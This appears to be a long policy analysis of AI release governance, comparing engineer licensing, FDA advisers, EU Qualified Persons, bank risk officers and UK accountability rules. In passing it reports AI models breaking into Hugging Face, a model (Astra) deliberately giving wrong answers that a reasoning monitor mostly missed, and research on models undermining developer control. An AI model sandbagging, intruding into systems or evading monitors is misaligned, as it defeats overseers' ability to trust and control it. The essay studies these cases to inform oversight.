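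The coldest previous launch had been at an O-ring temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), and soot had blown past the seals. The forecast for the new launch was about 26 degrees. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53 degrees. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

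Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, but its engineers did not. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four executives then voted to recommend the launch and left the other engineers out of the vote, as Boisjoly recounts in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*.

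Lund was an engineer and had presented the original recommendation. He testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had felt obliged to prove that it was not ready. It couldn't, because soot had also appeared after a launch at 75 degrees and Boisjoly had no data to quantify the extra risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even a prediction that every joint would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held. OpenAI's practice of acting when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability follows the rule Lund thought was right, because it requires evidence of safety rather than proof of danger.

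NASA wanted the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). Another Thiokol executive, Joseph Kilminster, signed instead. McDonald's refusal could not stop the launch because NASA would accept a colleague's signature, and nothing required the signer to be a licensed engineer with no stake in NASA's goodwill.

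Licensing law did not protect the engineers because it generally did not cover their work. As a manufacturer, Thiokol did not have to put a licensed engineer in charge. The shuttle launch did not require a professional seal, so even a licensed engineer would have had no document to withhold. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice.

If the law had required a seal, the decision might have gone to Lund, as the head of engineering. He could not then have set aside his engineering duties by acting as a manager, because a licence binds its holder in any job. But he had come to doubt his own case against launching, and might have sealed the recommendation to launch anyway. Boisjoly would have been more likely to stop the launch if he had held the seal.

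The duty to notify might also have saved the crew. The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched had they known all the facts. A telephone call to them could have been enough to stop the launch, even if Thiokol's engineers had no veto. OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap between its advisers and the board's safety committee.

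Both engineers suffered for speaking up. McDonald was isolated after he told investigators about the late-night debate. Boisjoly said NASA had tried to blackball him, and he spent the next 17 years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on ethics. A licence would have let him keep practising, but it could not have required an aerospace company to hire him.

### The industrial exemption

Thiokol's position was normal for a manufacturer. From about 1940, American companies lobbied for the industrial exemption, which lets a firm's employees design its products without a licence. Walesh reports that every state except Arkansas and Oklahoma has such an exemption. The terms vary by state, and Missouri's covers full-time employees whose engineering relates to products their employer makes, sells or installs. The great majority of practising engineers in the United States have no licence, according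 to Design World.

The case for the exemption resembles the case for letting executives decide on AI releases. The employer takes responsibility for its engineers' work and pays if the product hurts someone. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) supports the exemption for companies that have proper insurance and procedures to comply with laws and standards. It argues that such companies have enough at stake in the quality of their products to protect the public.

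Another reason to treat products differently from buildings is that a manufacturer can test prototypes to destruction, as a carmaker does when it crashes fifty cars before selling the first one. An owner can't load a finished hotel until it collapses, so an engineer has to certify the calculations in advance. AI models are more like cars in this respect, since every copy of a model is the same and evaluators can test it thousands of times. But tests help less with rare events, and they don't reveal much about users who set out to cause harm.

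NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* argues for ending the exemption. The society wants someone in the decision chain to have both technical expertise and a duty to put safety above all other considerations. Walesh blames the exemption for a culture that puts profit first, and lists Challenger and Boeing's 737 MAX among the results. He concedes in *Machine Design* that nobody has produced data showing that exemptions cause more deaths, and that disasters also happen under licensed engineers. His examples are weak evidence because most engineers in manufacturing are unlicensed, so most manufacturing disasters would involve unlicensed engineers even if licences made no difference.

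Ending the exemption might not give engineers control over what a company sells. In comments published by NSPE, an engineer with manufacturing experience observed that engineers in that field often lack the final say over whether a product leaves the plant. This engineer thought giving them that authority would be the most valuable reform. Without it, managers could still ship a product over a licensed employee's objections, just as they could over an unlicensed one's.

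### The licence that software engineers did not want

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing. Its council decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and would do little for the quality or reliability of software. It thought that knowledge of how to build dependable programs was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. The next year the ACM left a joint project to define the field's core knowledge because it thought the work had become tied to licensing.

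A national exam in software engineering followed in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings by early 2018. In April 2017, it drew 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam drew 317. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) decided to stop offering the software exam after April 2019.

Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, told NSPE (2018) that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards did not regulate the profession. The entry requirements also put people off. Candidates first had to pass the fundamentals exam, and IEEE-USA, the American arm of a large engineering society, said many competent software engineers' training had not prepared them for it.

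The failure shows that few software engineers will take two exams for a licence their employers don't require, but not whether a compulsory licence would have made software safer. The ACM's objection is more relevant to AI because it would apply even if the licence were compulsory.

### Proposals to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most detailed proposal for licensing AI engineers. Sharma argues that AI does harm largely because engineers either don't know how to build better systems or follow orders not to. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board with both expert and lay members would set the qualifications, oversee technical and ethical standards, and discipline engineers who broke them. People harmed by a system could sue its engineers for malpractice.

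One purpose of licensing engineers is to strengthen them against their employers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment. Likewise, Sharma writes, if the profession prohibited releasing the weights of highly capable models because it was against the public interest, Meta could not force its engineers to release them. Employers would also probably pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to pressure engineers to break the profession's rules.

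Sharma's opening example is a good argument for minimum standards. Developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and treating Covid-19, some of which went from design to use in about four weeks. One review found that none of the 62 models it examined, all of which used chest images, was fit for clinical use. Many of the faults were basic errors in training or testing. A profession could ban such errors because its members already recognise them as errors.

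Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, linked the proposal to the older idea of licensing software engineers, and a witness mentioned it at a Senate subcommittee hearing that September. Dana Suskind, a surgeon, argued in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (2025) that AI engineers should have their own oath. An oath might affect how engineers see their work, but an engineer without a licence would face no penalty from the profession for breaking it. Legislators have so far regulated companies instead. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require a licensed engineer to approve a release.

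As written, Sharma's licence would also miss some of the most serious risks. It covers people who build products for the public but not those who do research in labs, just as medical researchers do not have to be practising doctors. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a licensing law for frontier developers would need to cover training, testing and internal use as well as sale.

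### What the engineer would certify

A structural engineer can compare the load on a connection with the strength that the building code requires. The code also sets how much risk is acceptable, so an engineer can approve a bridge that meets the code's margin of safety even though every bridge has some chance of falling. An engineer who took the duty to hold safety "paramount" literally could never approve any bridge.

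AI engineers have no comparable code. If a licensed engineer at the invented developer had to certify that the biology model was "safe", they would have to decide how to weigh the people an attack might kill against the patients the model might help. The duty to put the public first would not resolve this, because both groups are part of the public. A licence would move that value judgement from the chief executive to the engineer without making it any more technical.

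The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that the lack of standards is the reason to create a profession, which would push its members to develop them. Medicine and law also rely on judgement that their practitioners cannot fully write down. A minimum standard can rule out the worst practices without covering every case.

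That reply works better for filters than for the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Engineers can observe when filters fail, but a whole profession gets as little feedback on its estimates of that chance as a single expert does.

| Statement an engineer might seal | What the engineer could check it against | Suitable for a seal? |
|---|---|---|
| The team ran every test it had planned, on the version going on sale | The test plan and records | Yes |
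| The filter stopped a stated set of attacks | Results that others can reproduce | Yes |
| The model gives novices no "meaningful" help with a biological threat | Nothing, until someone defines "meaningful" | Not yet |
| The chance of catastrophe is below 0.1 per cent | No feasible test | No |

Malpractice law would not fill the gap, because courts would judge a licensed AI engineer by what the profession customarily accepts, and following a minority opinion with responsible support is not malpractice. If the hypothetical developer's most optimistic expert had respectable supporters, an engineer could rely on that expert's estimate to approve the release under seal and have a good defence.

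### Who would discipline the engineers

A licensing board could still be useful for the statements an engineer can check, because it could punish carelessness before anyone was hurt. In an earlier example, a delay cost an evaluator $100,000 in share value. Suppose losing a licence would cost the evaluator $5 million in future earnings. If the board acted only after catastrophes, and a careless approval had a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to one, the expected penalty would be $5,000. If the board instead audited one approval in twenty and always detected carelessness, the expected penalty would be $250,000, more than the evaluator would lose by insisting on delay.

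Such audits would take money. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack the staff and funds to monitor doctors, and often seem slow, secretive and lenient. The proposal therefore includes proper funding, open proceedings and the option of letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. The board would also need a legal right to see confidential test results, since it could not judge an engineer's work from a redacted report.

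The people best able to judge frontier evaluators mostly work for a handful of developers. Expert board members would often be judging colleagues or competitors, and lay members would struggle to tell whether the experts were being fair. Professions also have a record of using safety rules to protect their incomes. NSPE's code once forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. Well-paid AI engineers could likewise support requirements that kept newcomers out, and large developers would meet those requirements more easily than small developers.

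A licensing board would also be too slow to stop a launch. Missouri filed its complaint 31 months after the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Licensing could delay a dangerous release only if an engineer refused to seal it.

### Large teams and work done by AI

Sharma thinks a seal suits AI development because the work involves so many people. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the choice of training data to red-teaming. NSPE allows an engineer to seal a whole project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have sealed their own parts. At the invented developer, a biologist could seal the laboratory results, a security engineer could seal the tests of the filter, and the head of safety could then seal the complete file.

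This would give someone a reason to look for dangers that each specialist might leave to another, as the engineer and the fabricator did with the Hyatt connection. But NSPE's code forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, and nobody is an expert in virology, computer security and machine learning at once. The head of safety could reasonably certify that qualified people had done each part and that their conclusions were consistent, but not that each conclusion was correct.

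The requirement of personal supervision is harder to meet when AI does the work. In Missouri, it is a misdemeanour for engineers to seal plans unless they, or people under their immediate supervision, prepared them. The state's board tried to discipline Bruce Bird for sealing plans whose earlier stages he had not supervised, even though he had reviewed and modified them. Ott Law notes that no one claimed the plans were substandard.

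AI now writes most of the leading developers' code. If AI agents wrote 500,000 lines to train and test a new model, an engineer checking 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. Even then, the engineer wouldn't know what the model can do, because its abilities come from training and nobody can determine them by inspecting the code the way an engineer calculates a beam's strength from a drawing.

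An engineer could use other AI systems to check the work but, under the reasoning in the Hyatt case, would still be responsible for anything those systems missed. Relying on AI would be no better a defence than Gillum's reliance on the fabricator, even if everyone in the industry did it. A careful engineer would therefore seal much less than the whole model. The seal might cover only test results that the engineer or a supervised colleague had reproduced, and exclude any that only an AI agent had checked.

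## Advice and veto in drug approval and banking

There is little evidence on whether engineers' seals prevent disasters. There is more evidence from drug approval and banking, because researchers have counted how often American drug officials follow their advisers and have compared banks with strong risk officers to banks with weak ones. European medicine factories show how a compulsory expert veto works, and British banks show what happens when a regulator holds named executives responsible for particular risks.

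### How often drug officials follow their advisers

A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. FDA staff review the evidence, and for some drugs the agency also consults an advisory committee. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, while others represent patients, consumers or the industry. The committee usually votes in public, but FDA officials make the decision and may go against the vote.

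Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88 per cent. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found 78 per cent agreement across 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it disagrees with them. It was stricter in three-quarters of disagreements in the 2019 study, but usually more lenient in the 2023 study.

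Much of the difference arises because the earlier study followed each case for only a year after the vote. In Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs, the results change with time.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, but FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Advisers against, but FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
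| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

After a year, the FDA had been stricter than its advisers in 22 of 30 disagreements (73 per cent), close to the earlier study's result. By November 2022, it had been more lenient in 20 of 25. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable vote therefore often delayed approval for a long time rather than preventing it. Some companies may have used the time to produce better evidence, so a late approval did not always mean officials had overruled their advisers. But the FDA rarely asked the committee about the new evidence.

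High agreement between the FDA and its advisers doesn't prove that the advisers have much influence. Daval and colleagues note that officials may find the advice convincing, but also that advisers may be predicting what officials already intend to do, or that the FDA may organise a meeting to favour the decision it wants. The agency also chooses when to ask for advice, and it held 50 meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021.

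Suppose officials would disagree with their advisers about 15 of 50 drugs. If they asked for advice on all 50, the agreement rate would be 70 per cent. If they asked about only 20, chosen to include just two of those 15, it would be 90 per cent. An AI company's chief executive could achieve an equally high rate by choosing which models the safety group reviewed.

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice of a divided committee, while press coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. The FDA also disagreed with its committees more often over safety measures than over approvals, although only 27 of the 376 meetings concerned safety measures, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

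### Aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen developed and sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested the drug would fail. With more data, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

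The FDA approved aducanumab the following June by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if an indirect measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid this way, so the advisers never voted on whether reducing it was likely to predict a benefit.

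Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that three members quit afterwards. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings. According to the same article, the FDA approved a product after a negative vote only six times in six years.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, saying the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Without that trial's results, nobody knows whether aducanumab works. A similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, which makes the officials' reliance on amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021. The advisers could still have been right that Biogen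 had not shown that aducanumab worked.

Although the committee lost, it had stated its objections in public, so doctors and insurers could take them into account. Customers of an AI company cannot do this if its safety group's advice stays secret.

### Elevidys

Experts disagreed over whether the FDA should approve Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This inherited disease destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and usually kills them as young adults. The FDA's own reviewers thought the evidence was too weak for approval, but in May 2023 an outside committee voted 8 to 6 in favour. Peter Marks, a blood and cancer specialist who headed the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled the reviewers, and in June the agency approved the treatment for children aged four and five.

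A larger trial then missed its main goal, because treated boys' movement scores improved only slightly more than those of boys on a placebo. Marks relied on other measures, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. In June 2024 he again overruled the reviewers, and also overruled two senior officials, to extend approval to most patients aged four or over, including those who could no longer walk.

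In 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, but about a week later it allowed Sarepta to resume supplying patients who could walk. In November the agency withdrew approval for patients who could not walk and added its strongest type of warning. By July 2026 Elevidys faced emerging competition and falling sales, and Sarepta had appointed a new chief executive, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

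If the reviewers had held a veto, the two teenagers would probably not have received the treatment. But the reviewers' main objection was that nobody had shown the treatment worked, so this does not show that they foresaw the deaths. A veto would also have denied the treatment to families willing to risk it against a fatal disease with few treatments. Marks was as much a medical expert as the people he overruled. The dispute was partly about how much uncertainty is acceptable when patients have little time, which medical training does not settle.

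Neither Marks nor the FDA stood to profit from sales of Elevidys. At an AI developer, the executive who can overrule the reviewers also runs the company that will sell the model. The FDA's record is therefore evidence about advice given to a public regulator that can already reject a manufacturer's drug. It probably makes an advisory structure inside a company look better than it is.

### Europe's Qualified Person

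European Union law gives an expert inside each medicine manufacturer a veto over sales. Every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who normally has a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine and two years' experience of testing medicines. The company may not sell a batch until this person certifies that the batch was made and checked as the law and the medicine's licence require, and the chief executive cannot sign instead. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, which gives the expert a reason to resist pressure, much as the risk of losing a licence does for an engineer.

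The veto works because the Qualified Person has a narrow question to answer. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and have fixed its specification, so the Qualified Person does not have to decide how many patients' lives would justify a given risk. If the specification requires each tablet to contain between 95 and 105 per cent of the stated dose, a batch at 91 per cent fails however badly the company needs the sale.

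Repetition also helps, because a Qualified Person at a factory that makes 200 batches a year makes 200 decisions, and complaints, inspections and later tests reveal many of the mistakes. Refusal is also easier to accept, since the factory loses only 0.5 per cent of its yearly output when one batch is rejected. A developer that releases four major models a year would lose a quarter of its launches by refusing one.

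A specification protects patients only from dangers that someone thought to include. In 2018 regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood pressure drug, after a probable carcinogen was found in ingredients from a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer had changed its process years earlier, but Qualified Persons had kept certifying the tablets because the standard tests did not cover that substance. An AI expert with the same kind of veto would be just as likely to approve a model with a dangerous ability that no test covered.

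### Risk officers in banks

Banks face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because the people who take risks often earn more by taking larger ones. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole business. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; final version 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied whether giving this officer more power affected the bank's risk.

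The study covered 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, from 1994 to 2009. It scored each company's risk management using an index of six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were the financial experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. The index does not record whether the officer could block a trade, so it measures status and oversight rather than veto power.

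Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk of large losses by how far its shares fell on the worst 5 per cent of trading days, about 13 days a year. The average fall was 4.7 per cent. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, the fall was about 13 per cent smaller the next year, which would bring the average down to roughly 4.1 per cent. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

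Strong risk officers may not have caused all of this, since a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. The aftermath of Russia's 1998 financial crisis gives this explanation some support, because the banks that suffered most did not strengthen their risk management more than others. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for lasting differences in culture by comparing each bank with itself over time. Their further tests suggested that changes in risk appetite could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) adds that a bank's wider governance seems to determine how strong its risk management is. A reckless company might therefore gain little from copying a careful one's organisation chart.

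Giving someone the title of chief risk officer was not enough to protect a bank. About 40 per cent of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all did by 2008, when many were in serious trouble.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared banks by whom their risk officer reported to, using 2006 data on 372 banks. They measured performance from July 2007 to December 2008 by share returns and return on equity (profit relative to stockholders' investment). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other measures of risk governance, such as having a separate risk committee, made no significant difference.

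This fits the worry that a chief executive will soften bad news before the directors hear it. But a bank whose risk officer reports directly to the board may also be more careful in other ways. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer on the executive board, so the comparison of reporting lines may rest on few banks. The results also measure outcomes for stockholders rather than the public.

Boards can also favor risk. Aebi and colleagues cite research in which banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, possibly because directors had encouraged risks that stockholders wanted. Reporting directly to the board helps most if its members have a reason to listen. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should have such a reason, but the Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership instead.

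### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires banks to give named people written responsibility for particular parts of the business. Regulators normally have to approve these people first. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if something goes wrong in the manager's area, but only if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

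These rules are stricter in some ways than the duties of American directors. Hickman (2023) explains in *Reforming Bank Culture* that a manager can breach them through carelessness as well as bad faith, and owes these duties to the regulator rather than to stockholders. The regulator can therefore act for people who own no shares in the bank.

In April 2018 the bank TSB made a decision much like a product launch when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. Up to 1.9 million people lost access. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had not made sure that the supplier was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined him £81,620. Regulators announced no penalty for the chief executive. Under a regime meant to make senior people accountable, the blame can therefore fall on a technical executive if that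 person's written responsibilities cover the failure.

The evidence about the regime's effects is mostly opinion. The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95 per cent of those that answered said that behaviour had improved. Banks have a reason to please their regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution in reading the result. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the firms surveyed were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulated.

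A separate survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board is more convincing. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This is a modest improvement, and the regime may not have caused it.

In interviews by Hickman and Brener (2024), reported in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, some senior people in the industry said that firms now made decisions more carefully and kept clearer records. Others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. Most thought the regime had done little to put people off senior jobs. Some extra caution would be welcome for a release that might kill thousands, but a manager who is mainly worried about blame may produce more paperwork without making the model safer.

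By early 2023 regulators had imposed only one penalty under the regime, a fine on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. Hickman considered the fine inadequate because it was a fraction of Staley's yearly pay. Cases may be rare because the regime prevents misconduct or because regulators seldom pursue it, and the people Hickman and Brener interviewed were divided on this.

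The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Under the plan in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), Parliament would repeal the detailed legal requirements for written statements of responsibilities and let regulators set their own. Most respondents to the consultation supported this, complaining that even minor changes meant updating the statements. Some warned that the repeal could make responsibilities less clear. A bill containing the reforms had its first reading in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

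### Which conditions AI developers share

| Condition | Where it helps | Does it hold for AI releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fixes the specification in advance | Qualified Person | For some tests and safeguards |
| Experts make many similar decisions and learn of their mistakes | Qualified Person | For attacks on filters, but not for catastrophes |
| The person who decides does not profit from approval | FDA | No |
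| Advisers vote in public | FDA committees | No, though developers could publish the votes |
| The risk officer reports to the board | Banks | Developers could arrange it |
| Named executives answer to a regulator for written responsibilities | British banks | Developers could name them, but a regulator would need new powers |

A new frontier model is more like a new drug than another batch of an old one. Its abilities may differ from those of earlier models, and nobody has yet decided whether its benefits outweigh its risks. An expert with a Qualified Person's veto could not make that decision by checking the model against a specification. But once someone has approved a model with particular safeguards, an expert could block the sale of any version that lacked them. This veto would suit updates and new ways of offering the same model, where a product team might otherwise weaken a filter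 without telling anyone.

AI developers also have much more reason than drug companies to fight a delay. A drug that waits 700 days after an unfavourable vote can still be valuable when it reaches the market, but a frontier model that waited as long would probably be obsolete. The developer's rivals may also release similar models in the meantime, whereas a patent usually stops other companies from selling a copy of a delayed drug.

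The banking arrangements are easier to transfer because they do not require anyone to agree on the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could name the executive responsible for each severe risk and let its head of safety report directly to the board. But a head of safety asking for a delay would still have far fewer past losses to cite than a bank's risk officer does.

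## Ways to divide the decision

A head of safety with no past catastrophes to cite may lose an argument with a chief executive who can point to lost sales. Several designs would give experts some authority that does not depend on winning that argument, and leave the rest with executives or the board.

### Limits the board sets in advance

The board could decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees a model's test results, and leave the experts to apply the limit. In January, the invented developer's directors might decide that no model may go on sale if its chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack exceeds 0.1 per cent. When the biology model is ready in June, the safety group would estimate that chance and compare it with the limit. This would prevent executives from relaxing the limit after a disappointing result, and biologists would not have to decide how many deaths a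 useful product is worth.

The weak point is the estimate, because if experts' figures range from 0.05 to 2 per cent, whoever chooses the expert can determine the result. The board would therefore also have to decide in advance who makes the estimates and how to combine them. For safeguards, it could set a standard that testers can measure, such as 1,000 hours of skilled attack without a serious failure.

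A strict limit also gives a company a reason not to notice that a model has crossed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic used this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the old rules, reaching a higher capability threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Developers have rarely published a numerical limit on risk, though their capability thresholds are a rough substitute.

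### Two consents, or a veto the board can lift

A company could require both the chief executive and the head of safety to approve a release, and let either of them stop it at any time. That would prevent one person under pressure to meet a launch date from releasing a model alone. Anthropic's 2025 rules came close to this by having the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

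Requiring a second approval also delays more safe models. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and, as in the earlier example of a veto, each approver would independently pass 30 per cent of the dangerous models and 90 per cent of the safe ones. Adding the second approver stops about one more dangerous release and holds back between eight and nine more safe models. If each needless delay costs $500 million, the second approval is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does more than about $4 billion of damage on average. Damage on that scale is plausible from a model that helps people make biological weapons, but much less likely from a chatbot that flatters people.

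A chief executive can defeat the rule by appointing a compliant head of safety, so the board would need to control that appointment. The head of safety may also refuse too often. Excessive refusals would be easier to challenge if the head of safety had to state what evidence would change each decision.

Under another design, the head of safety can block a launch, and only the board can lift the block. The board must do so by a recorded vote and give written reasons, which the company must disclose. This addresses the failure at Thiokol, where the officials who made the final decision never learned that engineers had objected. An objection would automatically reach the directors, and customers could read it, much as doctors could read the FDA committee's objections to aducanumab.

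This veto does little if a founder controls the board. Even an independent board might lift every block, which would make the veto only advisory. The disclosure could also be uninformative unless the rules required it to include the experts' objection, the risk estimate the directors relied on and how each director voted. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to adopt a stronger version by ending leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). No large developer's published rules contain the whole arrangement.

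### A better-informed board

Both the veto and the preset limit depend on well-informed directors. A board could appoint its own safety advisers, pay them from its own budget and meet them without executives present. OpenAI's SAG members, by contrast, need the company's leadership to reappoint them each year. Executives could still withhold information from the board's advisers, because the people who run the tests would work for the chief executive, so the advisers would need the right to question any evaluator and to order further tests. The banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, which is modest evidence for giving the board its own advisers.

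Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve any release above a certain capability level, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. If the directors did nothing, such a release would wait, whereas at OpenAI it would go ahead.

Anthropic has a narrower requirement: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. This covers the argument that the product lead in the hypothetical example made about the rival, which is tempting for any company under competitive pressure. Executives could avoid the vote by justifying the release on other grounds, just as they could avoid one under a capability-based rule by finding that the model was just below the threshold.

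Directors who receive the file the night before the decision will probably approve the release. If a three-month delay costs $500 million, giving them two weeks to read the file would cost about $77 million, or less if other launch work continued while they read.

### Safety cases as a way to check the experts

Directors who aren't specialists also need evidence in a form they can question. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends them for companies' own decisions and for government regulation.

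A safety case breaks a broad conclusion into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and each could become a claim. The developer would have to show that training does not reward this behaviour, that tests cannot provoke it, that it has not happened during internal use, and that people would detect the reasoning behind it. A director with no training in machine learning can ask what happens if the last claim is false. That would have been worth asking about Astra, because a monitor that read its reasoning missed most of its deliberate wrong answers.

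A director can also check how many claims must all be true for the conclusion to hold. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. A case is much stronger if it rests on several separate safeguards, any one of which would prevent the harm.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may choose favourable evidence or leave out a danger. A company could pay a second team to write the case against release and give the board both cases. Executives might also use a sound case to justify a release it does not cover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a case for supplying vetted laboratories does not support selling to everyone.

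OpenAI has committed to the idea more publicly than any other developer, but its September 2026 guidelines concern training runs and would not let a reader of the documents refuse a release.

### One model under three designs

Suppose the experts' estimates of the risk from a general release of the biology model still run from 0.05 to 2 per cent, with a geometric mean of 0.32 per cent. An attack would cost $1 trillion. A three-month delay would cost patients, other users and the company a total of $1 billion. Supplying only vetted laboratories during those months would reduce that cost by $300 million and carry a twentieth of the risk of a general release. For simplicity, assume that the larger trial and any repairs would remove the risk by the end of the delay, an assumption that favours waiting.

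The safety group refuses a general release under a preset limit of 0.1 per cent on the geometric mean of the risk estimates. It allows release to the vetted laboratories, where the estimated risk is 0.016 per cent.

When a release requires two consents, the outcome depends on what the head of safety believes. A head of safety who trusts the most pessimistic expert will consider even the vetted release too dangerous, delaying the model by three months.

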